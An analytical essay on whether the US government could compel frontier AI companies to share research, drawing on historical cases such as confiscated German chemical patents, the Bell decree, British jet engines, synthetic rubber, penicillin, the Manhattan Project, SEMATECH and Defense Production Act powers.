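Governments sometimes issue compulsory licences, which let others use a patented invention without its owner's consent. The United States did this on a large scale after the First World War. Congress authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents in November 1918, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed the chemical patents to American firms on the government's behalf.

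American firms took out licences on 727 of the more than 4,500 confiscated chemical patents. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared the 336 narrow categories of chemistry that contained these patents with about 6,900 others, using nearly 129,000 US patents from 1875 to 1939. After the war, patenting by Americans rose by about 20 per cent more in the categories with licences than in the rest.

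The gains took years to arrive. The strongest effects appear in patent applications from 1928 onwards, six to nine years after the government issued most of the licences. American firms had to build factories and train chemists, and German companies had left important details out of their patents. BASF, for example, withheld critical information about its process for making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate it. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed.

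Firms seem to have learned mostly by making the products themselves. Du Pont's own licences had about four times as much effect on its later patenting as licences that went to other firms. Even Du Pont struggled at first, and its early batches of blue indigo dye came out green.

Moser and Voena's main difficulty is that American firms chose which patents to license. The firms may have picked fields where demand was already growing, and would then have invented more there anyway. To check this, the study looked at all the patents that firms could have licensed, whether or not they did. The results suggest that the firms' choices made the effect look smaller, if anything, perhaps because they took licences where they were furthest behind. The size of the effect is less certain, because when Moser and Voena restricted the comparison to primary patent categories, the increase was only 8 per cent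 and no longer statistically significant, though a measure based on the number of licences was still significant.

### German firms that lost them

A company that loses control of its patents might invent less, because it expects to earn less from new ones, or it might invent more, to stay ahead of new competitors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, point out that theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, so they looked at what German inventors did after the confiscation.

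Baten and colleagues' working paper, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015), covers 79,591 chemical patents that inventors applied for in Germany between 1900 and 1930. After 1918, German inventors increased their patenting more in fields where American firms had taken licences than in other fields, and the extra increase was 28 per cent of the pre-war level. Some of the new patents may have had little value except as legal obstacles to competitors, but the extra increase was still 17 per cent when the researchers counted only patents that their owners had paid to keep for at least five years.

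Fifty German firms owned most of the licensed patents. In the affected fields, their patenting rose by 91 per cent relative to that of other German firms. The increase is 35 per cent if the data end in 1924, before the largest firms merged to form IG Farben.

Baten and colleagues think competition probably explains the increase, because it was largest in fields that had previously had little competition. They cite a theory that more competition encourages invention where competition is weak and discourages it where competition is already strong. Frontier AI companies already compete fiercely, so forcing them to share might not increase invention in the same way.

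The German fields with licences already produced about twice as many patents as the others before 1918, and their patenting may have been growing slightly faster. Adjusting for earlier trends did not remove the effect. But in azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German patenting fell from about 29 a year to 24. Baten and colleagues attribute the fall to the collapse of wartime demand, which left German dye-makers with more factories than they needed.

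These firms also lost much less than an AI company might. The United States had taken their property there, including their American patents, but they kept their patents, factories and chemists in Germany and were patenting in the United States again during the 1920s. An American AI company forced to give its methods to OpenAI or Google would lose its advantage in its main market, and its competitors could use the methods immediately.

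### The Bell decree of 1956

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared these patents with closely matched patents from other companies.

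Over the first five years, other companies' patents cited Bell's about 17 per cent more often than they otherwise would have, or roughly 1,000 extra citations. According to VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, more than two-thirds of the increase came from young companies, small companies and individual inventors. Citations are an imperfect measure, because some inventors may have become more willing to acknowledge Bell's patents once Bell could no longer charge for them.

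The lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, so newcomers could use Bell's patents for free but had few customers for telephone equipment. An AI company could have a similar problem if it received a leading company's methods but could not get enough chips to use them.

Bell had little reason to stop inventing. The settlement kept it out of most businesses other than telephones, so it lost few sales when other companies used its inventions elsewhere. It could also charge reasonable royalties on later patents. A frontier AI company would be in a weaker position because the companies most able to use its methods also compete for its customers.

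### Why patent pools had the opposite effect

In a patent pool, several owners agree to let each other use their patents, and often license them to outsiders as a package. The best-known studies found that pools reduced invention, even though they resemble a voluntary version of compulsory licensing.

Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser published the first of these studies in 2010, on the Sewing Machine Combination, a patent pool that leading manufacturers and patent owners formed in 1856 to end their lawsuits against each other. They found that members patented less while the pool lasted, which alone might mean only that they needed fewer patents once they stopped suing each other. But the machines' speed, measured in stitches per minute, also improved more slowly until the pool ended in 1877.

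In 2016 they published a broader study of 20 American industries in which companies formed pools in the 1930s, when the government had relaxed antitrust enforcement. Patenting fell by about 14 per cent after a pool formed. The decline was mainly in fields where competing companies had pooled alternative ways of doing the same thing.

Competition probably explains much of the difference from compulsory licensing. The licences of 1919 gave German firms new American competitors. A pool of rival technologies lets each member use the others' inventions, so none has to invent something better to stay in business. American chemical firms also had decades of German work to learn from, while members of a pool were often already among the leaders in their industry.

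Pools can also cover future inventions. Many pool agreements contain a grant-back clause, which requires members to share their later improvements. Such a clause can affect incentives very differently from an order to share past work.

Suppose a research project costs a company 50, and the result will earn it 100 if it can keep the secret and 40 if it has to share. If the government demands the result after the company has finished, the company earns 60 less, but the research exists and others can use it. If the company knows about the demand in advance, it will not start the project, because it would spend 50 to earn 40.

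If the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of having to share, it expects to earn 70 on average and goes ahead. It would abandon the project if it put the chance above about 83 per cent. Paying the company 20 for a shared result would make the project worthwhile even if sharing were certain.

An order that covers only past inventions can therefore be fairly harmless, as long as companies believe the government will not repeat it. Moser and Voena suggest this may explain why German firms returned to the American market so quickly. They think a single response to an emergency may do only limited damage to incentives, but they call for more research.

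Companies choose when to form pools, which weakens the evidence on their effects. They may form them when an industry is maturing or lawsuits have become expensive, and invention might then have slowed even without a pool. The companies in these studies were also trying to protect their profits. A government-run AI project could use the same kind of agreement and still set demanding targets, but it would have to replace the pressure from competition.

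### Wartime secrecy orders

The US government has also stopped inventors from sharing their work. During the Second World War, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors under these orders could not publish their inventions or apply for patents abroad, and for most of them the restrictions lasted until the end of the war.

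The economist Daniel Gross found that secrecy orders reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made the secret inventions harder to turn into products. Companies that had received orders shifted their patenting towards other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. As far as Gross could tell, the orders did keep the technology out of public view.

This matters for a pooled AI project because the government would probably classify much of its research. Companies in the project might then learn more from each other, while universities, start-ups and everyone else outside it learned less. Companies might also avoid research they expected officials to classify, particularly if it could otherwise lead to a profitable product.

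The government chose these inventions because they mattered to the war, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Demand for radar and similar technology changed abruptly when the war ended. Some companies may also have continued the same research under military contracts without applying for patents. If so, the figures would exaggerate how far those companies had moved away from it.

### How far these findings apply to AI

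Anyone can read a patent, so compulsory licensing gave American chemical firms permission to use German inventions but little new information about how to make them work. An order to share AI secrets would transfer the information itself, so it could have a larger and faster effect. The recipients would also be months behind the leaders instead of decades, and most would already have suitable chips and staff.

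The programming contest may be a better guide than the chemical industry to how quickly AI companies could use each other's secrets. Participants read a competitor's code, improved it and submitted the result within the same two weeks. AI companies would need longer to adapt a method to their own models and test it in a large training run, but probably not the six to nine years that American chemists took.

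A reluctant company could still slow its rivals by leaving out details. BASF omitted essential details from a patent even though it had strong reason to want valid legal protection. An AI company ordered by the government to write up its methods would have even less reason to include everything, and its rivals might discover a missing detail only after an expensive training run had failed.

AI companies might also respond differently from the German firms, which applied for more patents after the confiscation and so published at least some of what they had found. AI companies rely mainly on secrecy, so they could put less in writing or tell fewer employees how a method works. The licensing studies measure invention by counting patents and citations, so they give little indication of how likely this is.

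German chemists had done their research long before anyone expected the United States to take their patents. AI companies have had more warning, because proposals for a national project have been circulating since 2024. If they think an order is likely, they could lose some of their incentive to do research before the government acts.

An intelligence explosion would also make it hard to limit sharing to past work, because the government would have to keep collecting new methods as the old ones went out of date. The companies would quickly learn that each new discovery would go to their rivals. This continued sharing would resemble the open contest and patent pools with grant-back clauses more closely than the seizure of German patents. Effort fell in the contest, and invention slowed in the pools Lampe and Moser studied.

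The open group produced the best algorithm with less than a third of the closed group's submissions, so less effort doesn't necessarily mean worse research. But those participants lost only some spare time and a chance at a few hundred dollars. An AI company that expected to have to give away its discoveries could move chips from research to paying customers long before a court or an inspector noticed.

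## Government programmes that made rival firms share research

The German chemical companies lost patents on work they had already finished. A government that took control of AI research during an intelligence explosion would have the harder task of making rival companies share work that was still under way. Britain and the United States tried to do this several times in the twentieth century, mostly during the Second World War. The companies usually shared enough to fill the government's orders, but protected whatever would matter most in the peacetime market.

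### Jet engines in wartime Britain

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930 and later developed it through a small company called Power Jets. From July 1939 the government paid all the company's costs. Power Jets could not build engines in quantity, so in 1940 the Air Ministry brought in the car-maker Rover to prepare the engine for production. According to Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, the partnership was in difficulty within months.

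Arthur Tedder, who ran research and development at the ministry, wanted the engineers at Power Jets and Rover to be completely frank with each other. He also saw that the companies would need to agree on who would own later inventions, but they could not. Power Jets believed Rover was after a share of the post-war market, and Rover's managing director refused the safeguards Power Jets wanted.

Whittle's engine reversed the flow of air twice between the compressor and the turbine. This kept the engine short, but it wasted power and required metalwork that only highly skilled workers could do. Rover's engineers designed a version in which the air went straight through and built it in secret, apparently with encouragement from the official in charge of engine development. Power Jets learned of it only in 1942. The Minister of Aircraft Production had assured Parliament in November 1941 that aircraft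 firms were pooling technical information willingly and that the arrangements were "fully satisfactory" (Hansard, 1941).

Rover's straight-through engine was a better design, but Rover put it aside after a furious dispute with Power Jets. Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet work in early 1943 and developed the engine, which raised the top speed of the Meteor, Britain's first jet fighter, from 415 to 470 miles an hour. Access to Whittle's work had helped Rover design a better engine, but the dispute over ownership delayed its development.

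The new Ministry of Aircraft Production also set up the Gas Turbine Collaboration Committee to bring together a wider group of companies. The committee first met on 1 November 1941, according to The National Archives' *Ministry of Aircraft Production and successors*. Its members included Power Jets, Rolls-Royce, de Havilland, Bristol, Armstrong-Siddeley and Metropolitan-Vickers. Specialist panels exchanged technical details and performance figures for the engines each firm was developing, mostly under government contracts.

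Harold Roxbee Cox, the government scientist who created the committee, recalled that the firms hesitated to share their ideas with Whittle or each other. In a memoir quoted in the Lord Kings Norton Archive's *Gas Turbine Collaboration Committee*, he says he persuaded them to patent any obvious extension of the technology first, so that they could then discuss it safely. Patents would reassure AI companies less, because outsiders can't easily tell which methods a company used to train a model, whereas a competitor can take an engine apart to see whether it copies a patented design.

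Sharing helped de Havilland, a capable newcomer, take the technical lead from Power Jets. De Havilland began studying jet engines in early 1941, with unrestricted access to Power Jets' data and substantial help from government scientists. In under two years it had an engine that produced 1,700 pounds of thrust, at a time when the ministry limited Rover's engines to 1,000. The Meteor first flew in March 1943 with de Havilland's engines.

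Metropolitan-Vickers, which made heavy electrical equipment, benefited less from access to the same information. *Metropolitan Vickers, the Gas Turbine, and the State* (2013) argues that the company's engines were technically advanced but that it had no organisation for developing them into products. It sold its aircraft designs after the war. Roxbee Cox thought Rolls-Royce, which had such an organisation, benefited most from the committee. In October 1944 Rolls-Royce ran the most powerful jet engine in the world, six months after starting the project.

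Sharing was also easier with a company that did not threaten Power Jets' position in Britain. In October 1941 Britain sent the American company General Electric a dismantled Whittle engine, drawings of the newer model and two engineers from Power Jets. General Electric had already learned to make turbine blades that withstood great heat, and it made a success of the design. According to *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet* (Jones, 2013), General Electric's relationship with Whittle seems to have been quite different from Rover's.

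Production totals are weak evidence about whether sharing sped up British jet research. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, gives totals of about 745 British jet engines and almost 6,500 German ones by the end of the war. But Giffard (2016), in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, argues that Germany was making a cheap substitute for the piston engines it could no longer build in sufficient numbers. The German Jumo 004 needed an overhaul after 25 hours and the British Welland after 150. Budrass thinks Giffard is unfair to the German engineers, and points out that the British programme gained momentum only late in the war. The rapid progress of de Havilland and Rolls-Royce is better evidence that sharing sped up the research.

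### The nationalisation of Power Jets

By the end of 1942 officials had lost patience with Power Jets. They proposed that Rolls-Royce take it over, but they could not force one private company to sell itself to another. Stafford Cripps, the new Minister of Aircraft Production, decided to buy Power Jets for the state and turn it into a national research centre.

The directors had little choice but to sell. Cripps told Parliament that the government would soon take back the factory it had built for Power Jets, and that he had offered to buy the whole business instead (Hansard, 1944). In private he had also threatened to move the workforce to a new government company and leave Power Jets with only its patents. The shareholders received about £135,500. By then the government had spent about £1.3 million on the company, more than 60 times what private investors had put in.

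Cripps had this leverage because the state owned the factory, paid the wages and was the only customer. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, own or rent their data centres and sell to customers around the world, so the American government could not make the same threat as easily.

The takeover did not immediately drive the staff away. The new company, Power Jets (Research and Development), absorbed the government's own jet engine researchers in April 1944 and grew from 1,086 to 1,327 employees in its first year, though some of the government scientists resented the merger. The growth is weak evidence about how AI researchers would react, because British workers in 1944 could not change jobs freely and the government could direct them to other work.

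The more serious trouble was over the company's purpose. Cripps had promised that private firms would receive the results of its research (this is also recorded in Hansard), but Whittle wanted the company to design complete engines and build trial batches. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland threatened to stop collaborating if it did. They were willing to use a government laboratory's findings, but not to share their own with a government-owned competitor.

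In early 1946 the government sided with the manufacturers and decided to turn the company into a research establishment that would not develop its own engines. Whittle had resigned in January, and 16 engineers followed. E. Colston Shepherd explained that spring in *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry* that they could not accept solving other firms' problems without ever producing an engine themselves. An AI researcher might feel the same way in a national laboratory whose discoveries companies turned into models.

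Historians disagree about how much Britain lost by nationalising Power Jets. A catalogue of Whittle's papers by the Centre for Scientific Archives says nationalisation hastened the break-up of a remarkably talented team. Giffard gives most of the credit for usable engines to the established manufacturers. In a review of Giffard's book, Mark Russell explains that production engineers constantly found problems that designers had to fix, and that Power Jets would have slowed this process by leading the design while subcontracting the manufacture. Nahum also thinks Whittle's plan to lead the post-war industry was unrealistic. Budrass is more sympathetic, and asks whether Power Jets fought so hard over patents because officials had forced it to cooperate with a much larger company whose intentions it could not judge.

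Even if all of these views are right, the programme may still have sped up jet research as a whole. By the time Whittle's team resigned, Rolls-Royce and de Havilland already had most of what it knew. Shepherd thought Power Jets could have kept its monopoly without government control, but that jet engines would then have advanced more slowly. Sharing was still a real loss for the companies that gave ideas away. One British parts-maker valued the ideas it had given the United States for free at $5 million.

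### Synthetic rubber in the United States

In early 1942 Japan cut off almost all of America's supply of natural rubber. Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, calls rubber the one strategic material for which the country had effectively no domestic source. The German company I.G. Farben had already invented a substitute for use in tyres, Buna S, which was made from butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to it because the two companies had shared research before the war.

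Time reported that on 19 December 1941, under pressure from the Justice Department, the American owners of synthetic rubber patents pooled them in the government's Rubber Reserve Company. Standard Oil and the four largest tyre companies could all use the Buna S patents without paying royalties, and they exchanged technical information through a committee. Rubber Reserve could pass this information to other companies that worked for it if they shared their own.

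The government took nearly all the financial risk. It paid for 15 Buna S plants, leased them to the companies for a dollar a year and refunded their production costs. Streb's *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* reports that output rose from 231 tonnes in 1941 to about 3,800 in 1942, 185,000 in 1943 and 731,000 in 1945. Once the companies had pooled their patents, the main obstacles were building the plants and getting enough butadiene.

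Robert Solo, an economist who studied the programme for the Senate, accepted that the agreements had prevented patent disputes and let new companies start running complex plants quickly, but in *Synthetic Rubber* (1959) he found serious faults in how companies exchanged information. The committee worked well enough for a few large firms. In the bigger groups that made butadiene and styrene, requests had to go through one part-time technical adviser, who also helped run a research institute in Pittsburgh and arbitrated patent disputes. A company could ask for a particular piece of data only if it already knew that a rival had it, and newcomers rarely knew this.

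AI might make this sort of exchange much easier. An agent with access to every company's records could search for relevant experiments without anyone needing to know in advance that they existed. But that access would create the security problem that the Manhattan Project faced.

The royalty rules were harder to excuse, because they discouraged companies from adopting a rival's better process. Rubber Reserve paid each butadiene producer an eighth of a cent per pound to cover the use of patents, so a plant that made 100 million pounds a year would receive $125,000. If the plant used only its own processes, the company kept the money. If the plant switched entirely to a rival's process, the rival could claim all the money. Because the government refunded production costs, the company gained nothing from a cheaper process and could lose its royalties by adopting it.

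Rubber Reserve also had hardly any technical staff and could not tell whether the companies' research was worth paying for. Thurman Arnold, the government's chief antitrust lawyer, alleged in a July 1942 memorandum that officials with links to Standard Oil's partners were rejecting processes proposed by outsiders. Solo saw no conspiracy in the record and thought the large companies ran the programme because nobody in the government could. A government that pooled AI research would be in the same position if it relied on the leading companies to explain which of their methods mattered.

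### Whether sharing rubber research weakened invention

Solo's most important criticism was that the agreements paid companies for research whether or not it succeeded. A company received the same payment whether it developed a better rubber or did nothing, and its competitors could use anything it invented.

Streb also compares the American companies with I.G. Farben, which kept its patents and had a monopoly in Germany. American investigators who reached its laboratories at the end of the war found several ideas that their own industry had not developed. One was "cold rubber", which could be made at 10°C in the same 12 hours that American plants needed at 50°C. Another was a way of adding mineral oil to make the rubber go further.

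American companies quickly turned these ideas into products, so Streb concludes that they had always been able to do so but had lacked a reason to. During the war they concentrated on small improvements that rivals could not easily copy because they depended on the skill of particular employees. They also used government research money to equip laboratories for the competition they expected later. Morris (2017), a history of the government's rubber research from 1942 to 1956, also judges the cooperative programme ultimately a failure, and concludes that such programmes are better at improving existing products than at creating new ones.

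But the government wanted tyres as soon as possible, and a better manufacturing process in 1948 would not have been worth losing rubber in 1944. I.G. Farben would also probably have been ahead whatever the rules on patents, because it had been working on synthetic rubber since 1926, while most of the American companies began by copying its invention.

Streb's comparison also does not separate the effects of sharing from those of the contracts. At I.G. Farben's first plant, which in effect sold at fixed prices, the cost of Buna S fell by 36 per cent between 1939 and early 1944. American companies were reimbursed for their costs, and Streb calculates that those costs would hardly have fallen between 1943 and 1949 if the companies had used cheap, oil-based butadiene from the start. If the companies made little effort to cut costs, their contracts may also explain why they made little effort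 to invent.

American plants began making cold rubber in 1948, while the government still owned them and the sharing rules were still in force. The companies were therefore willing to develop a promising idea under those rules once somebody else had done the early research. The evidence supports a narrower version of Solo's claim: sharing helped spread known methods but probably hindered the search for the next one. That harm took years to appear in the rubber industry, but in an intelligence explosion the next method might be needed within weeks.

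### Penicillin

American drug companies kept more control over what they shared than the rubber companies did. By 1941 scientists at Oxford had shown that penicillin could cure serious infections, but they could make only tiny amounts. Two of them, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, took samples of the mould to the United States that summer. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, soon found that the mould produced far more penicillin in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch.

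The Committee on Medical Research, which directed American wartime medical research, met Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle in the autumn and winter of 1941. The companies agreed to do their research separately and keep the committee informed, but the committee could pass a company's findings to its rivals only with that company's permission. Merck and Squibb chose to go further and agreed in February 1942 to share their research with each other. Pfizer joined them in September.

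From 1943 the War Production Board organised a larger effort with about 20 companies. Public laboratories gave all of them the most productive strains of mould. The companies tended to be less open about their own fermentation methods, because nobody had a patent on penicillin itself and the manufacturer with the best process would have the advantage after the war. Pfizer, for example, had made citric acid by fermentation for years and became the leading producer after opening a plant with deep fermentation tanks in March 1944.

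Most of the companies paid for their own plants, with help from tax concessions. American penicillin output rose more than 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. Progress was rapid despite the gaps in the exchange, though nobody can say how much faster it would have been without them. Much of the progress came from knowledge that no company owned, such as the work at Peoria and the better strains of mould.

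The government also sponsored a joint American and British effort to make penicillin chemically, without mould. Companies and universities exchanged detailed reports under formal agreements, and around a thousand chemists took part. They had not found a practical process by the end of the war, and nobody fully synthesised penicillin until 1957. Chemists did not yet know how to solve the problem, and sharing more research could not make up for that. If a pooled AI project met a similar obstacle, adding researchers and sharing information among them might not help much either.

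### Secrecy and speed in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a national AI project, but its companies did not have to share much with competitors because most of them had separate jobs. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium, while Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran plants that separated uranium. The project's main lesson is about how much its own members should know about each other's work.

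General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, wanted each person to know everything they needed for their job and nothing else. This limited what any one spy could steal. Groves also thought it kept scientists from wasting time on other people's problems.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that its scientists could not design a bomb without knowing about each other's work. He held a weekly meeting where the scientific staff could hear about all the main lines of work, which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, reluctantly accepted. This openness helped in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that one of the two planned bomb designs would not work with plutonium from the new reactors. Oppenheimer reorganised most of the laboratory around a different design within weeks. He probably could not have done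 that if only a handful of people had understood the problem.

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described how secrecy had slowed work there. The army had recruited technically trained young soldiers to run calculating machines but had not told them what the calculations were for. By Feynman's account, the group completed three problems in the nine months before he got permission to explain the project and nine in the next three months, a ninefold increase in speed. The soldiers also invented better ways to organise the calculations during those three months, but Feynman thought they did so because they now understood the purpose of the work.

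Secrecy created dangers as well as delays. Staff at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that uranium dissolved in water could start a chain reaction in much smaller quantities than dry metal, so they were storing it in ways that could have caused a fatal accident. Los Alamos had to insist on explaining the danger to them. Secrecy could create similar dangers in an AI project if officials hid details of a new model from the people responsible for keeping it under control.

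Groves's rules also separated the project from useful work elsewhere in the government. The navy had been developing its own way to enrich uranium, but the two programmes exchanged little information. In 1944 Oppenheimer realised that the navy's method could supply partly enriched uranium to the army's plants and speed them up. Groves began building a plant within weeks, but he could have started much earlier.

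On the other hand, openness at Los Alamos helped Klaus Fuchs spy for the Soviet Union, because as a member of the scientific staff he could learn about much more than his own calculations. Dividing information probably reduced what each spy could learn, although the Soviet agent George Koval still passed on secrets from the production plants.

The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium before it could use what Fuchs stole, whereas a developer with enough chips could use stolen code or model weights within days. Openness could therefore do more harm in an AI project than it did in the bomb project. It could also be more useful, because AI methods interact and a change in one part of training can spoil another. Los Alamos balanced openness against secrecy by letting scientists talk fairly freely inside a guarded and isolated site, while most people elsewhere in the project knew very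 little. An AI project could copy this arrangement, but it would have to persuade researchers to live with the isolation.

DuPont had no commercial plans for what it learned in the project. It agreed in late 1942 to build and run the plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It gave up any patents, and the government protected it against losses. DuPont had suffered from accusations in the 1930s that it profited from war, and it wanted to leave the nuclear business as soon as the war ended. General Electric replaced it in 1946.

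Some of the physicists in Chicago who had designed the reactor resented handing it to an industrial company, much as Power Jets resented Rover. But DuPont's engineers changed the design openly. They left room for about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and nobody had to argue about who owned the improvement. When the first large reactor unexpectedly shut down in September 1944 because it was producing a gas that absorbed neutrons, DuPont overcame the problem by filling the extra channels, which saved the project months.

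### SEMATECH and the chip industry

Companies that sell to the public in peacetime are less willing to share research. Fourteen American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987 after losing much of their market to Japanese competitors. The government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members together paid a similar amount. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, up to $15 million.

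SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop manufacturing processes together. IBM and AT&T each contributed a process to start the work, but members were reluctant to share their latest methods with direct competitors. Within a few years SEMATECH had turned mainly to helping the suppliers that made equipment for all of them. Every member benefited from better machines without having to show its rivals how it used them. The change did not suit every member, and three of the smaller ones, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in the early 1990s.

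In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared the spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies. They estimated that joining led the members to cut their total research and development spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9 per cent. Irwin and Klenow thought the companies might have been duplicating less of each other's work, and so getting the same research for less money, rather than making less effort.

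Spending figures alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the members may have differed from other companies in ways the comparison missed. But the consortium continued after its government funding ended in 1996, which suggests the remaining members thought the shared research was worth paying for. American chip companies had regained much of their market share by then. SEMATECH probably helped, but so did Intel's success with microprocessors and Japan's economic troubles.

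SEMATECH's approach would suit research on more reliable chips, security or tools for testing models better than some other AI research, because companies could probably cooperate on these without exposing the methods that set them apart. A government that wanted their best training methods would be asking for the kind of knowledge that SEMATECH's members withheld.

### Which conditions an intelligence explosion would share

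The five programmes differed in who bought the product, who paid, what the companies were trying to make, and how they expected to use the knowledge later.

| Programme | Main customer | Goal | Who paid | Commercial interest afterwards | What companies shared least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British jet engines | Government | Usable engines, then better ones | Almost entirely the government | Very strong | Improvements whose ownership was unclear |
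| Synthetic rubber | Government | Large amounts of a known material | Almost entirely the government | Uncertain while natural rubber was cheap | New inventions, if Streb is right |
| Penicillin | Mainly the armed forces | Large amounts of a known drug | Mostly the companies | Strong | Fermentation methods |
| Manhattan Project | Government | A working bomb | Government | Weak for DuPont | Little, as few of the firms were rivals |
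| SEMATECH | Computer makers and other businesses | Better chip manufacturing | Government and members equally | Very strong | Their latest manufacturing processes |

War helped in four of the cases, partly through patriotism and partly because companies had few other customers and workers had fewer other jobs to move to. An intelligence explosion might frighten people enough to create a similar sense of emergency, especially if China seemed close behind. Without a war, though, AI companies would still have commercial customers and investors who expected a return, and their researchers could still resign.

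The government could become a much larger customer by ordering AI for defence or public services, but AI companies would still have other customers, and the government would struggle to change that. British officials could tell Power Jets what to do because there was no other market for a jet engine in 1942. A frontier AI company could use the same compute to answer questions for the public or to work for the government, so the government would have to pay as much as the company would have earned from the public.

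A clear goal made sharing easier to manage. Officials could count tonnes of rubber or doses of penicillin and see which factories were falling behind. In an AI project, officials could measure a model's test scores, or the compute a company needed to reach a given score, which might be enough if the project aimed to spread known methods. Those measures would help less in choosing which untested ideas to pursue. Safety is harder to measure than test scores or compute, so a project could meet its capability targets while neglecting safety research.

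Guaranteed payment is the condition a government could reproduce most easily. It could cover the companies' costs, as it did for rubber, and let them keep running their own data centres. But refunding costs would not compensate a company for giving up its lead, and the rubber programme suggests it would do little to encourage new ideas. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar because it did not want the business, but OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build advanced AI, so they would probably ask for much more, including some say over how others used their work.

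An intelligence explosion would differ most from the successful programmes in how soon companies expected to compete. Rover hid a better engine to protect its position in a market that was still years away. An AI company might expect the decisive competition to begin within months, or believe it had already begun, so it would have a stronger reason to withhold its newest methods. The closest examples are the jet engine dispute and SEMATECH, in which companies shared unevenly and guarded what set them apart. The rubber and penicillin programmes are less reliable guides, because their main task was to make more of something that already existed.

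Rivals might share more if they knew in advance who would own the results and who could use them. Tedder understood this in April 1940, when Rover had just joined the jet programme. In the summer of 1942, his successors were still drafting terms to settle the dispute between the two companies.

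## What United States law allows and what the government has tried

During the Second World War, Congress gave the president power to take over factories. A president today could still order an AI company to sell the government access to its models, and could also demand the company's records and direct chips to a government project. But seizing a company or giving its secrets to competitors would probably need a new law, and the government would have to pay for what it took. In 2026 officials got several promises and earlier access to new models, but no research secrets as far as is publicly known.

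### Taking control without Congress

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither gave it to Truman.

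Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. The steel seizure fell into the weakest group, because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents this kind of power and decided against it.

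An executive order taking over AI companies would face a similar objection. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A court could easily read this as Congress refusing to give the president that power. One seizure law from the period survives in the Selective Service Act. It lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses to make "articles or materials" for the armed forces, provided the government pays, but this wording fits a missile factory much better than an AI company.

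The steel companies won after eight weeks, which is very fast for the Supreme Court. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, eight weeks would bring about as much progress as a year and a half does now. The court could return the steel mills, but officials or competitors who had learned a company's training method would still know it after a ruling. An AI company would therefore need an injunction within days, but judges are often reluctant to overrule a president who claims national security is at stake.

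### What the Defense Production Act allows

Four of the Act's powers could matter to a government that wanted more control over AI research.

| Power | What it could obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Models or computing services, ahead of other customers | A company can refuse to supply something it does not normally sell |
| Allocation | Chips or data-centre space for a chosen project | To control a civilian market, the president must find the material scarce and essential to defence |
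| Information-gathering | Records, inspections and sworn testimony | Officials must need the information for purposes the Act covers |
| Voluntary agreements | Joint work by competitors, with protection from antitrust law | The companies have to agree |

OpenAI and Anthropic already sell access to their models, so officials could probably use a priority order to get access ahead of other customers. Training methods would be harder to obtain this way because neither company sells them. The Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information, but only information that goes with using a product, and a customer can use a model without knowing how the company trained it. The definition of "services" includes development work, so an order to do new research for the government might be easier to defend than an order to hand over past research. The courts have not settled either question.

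Concentrating American compute in one government project would depend on the allocation power. To use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced AI chips might well qualify. Officials have rarely used this power since the Cold War, though they did in 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country during the pandemic.

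President Biden used the information power in 2023 to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. He also asked how companies protected their model weights, but did not ask for their methods. President Trump cancelled the requirement after returning to office. A later president could try to demand more. A company would probably hand over test results but fight a request for its code.

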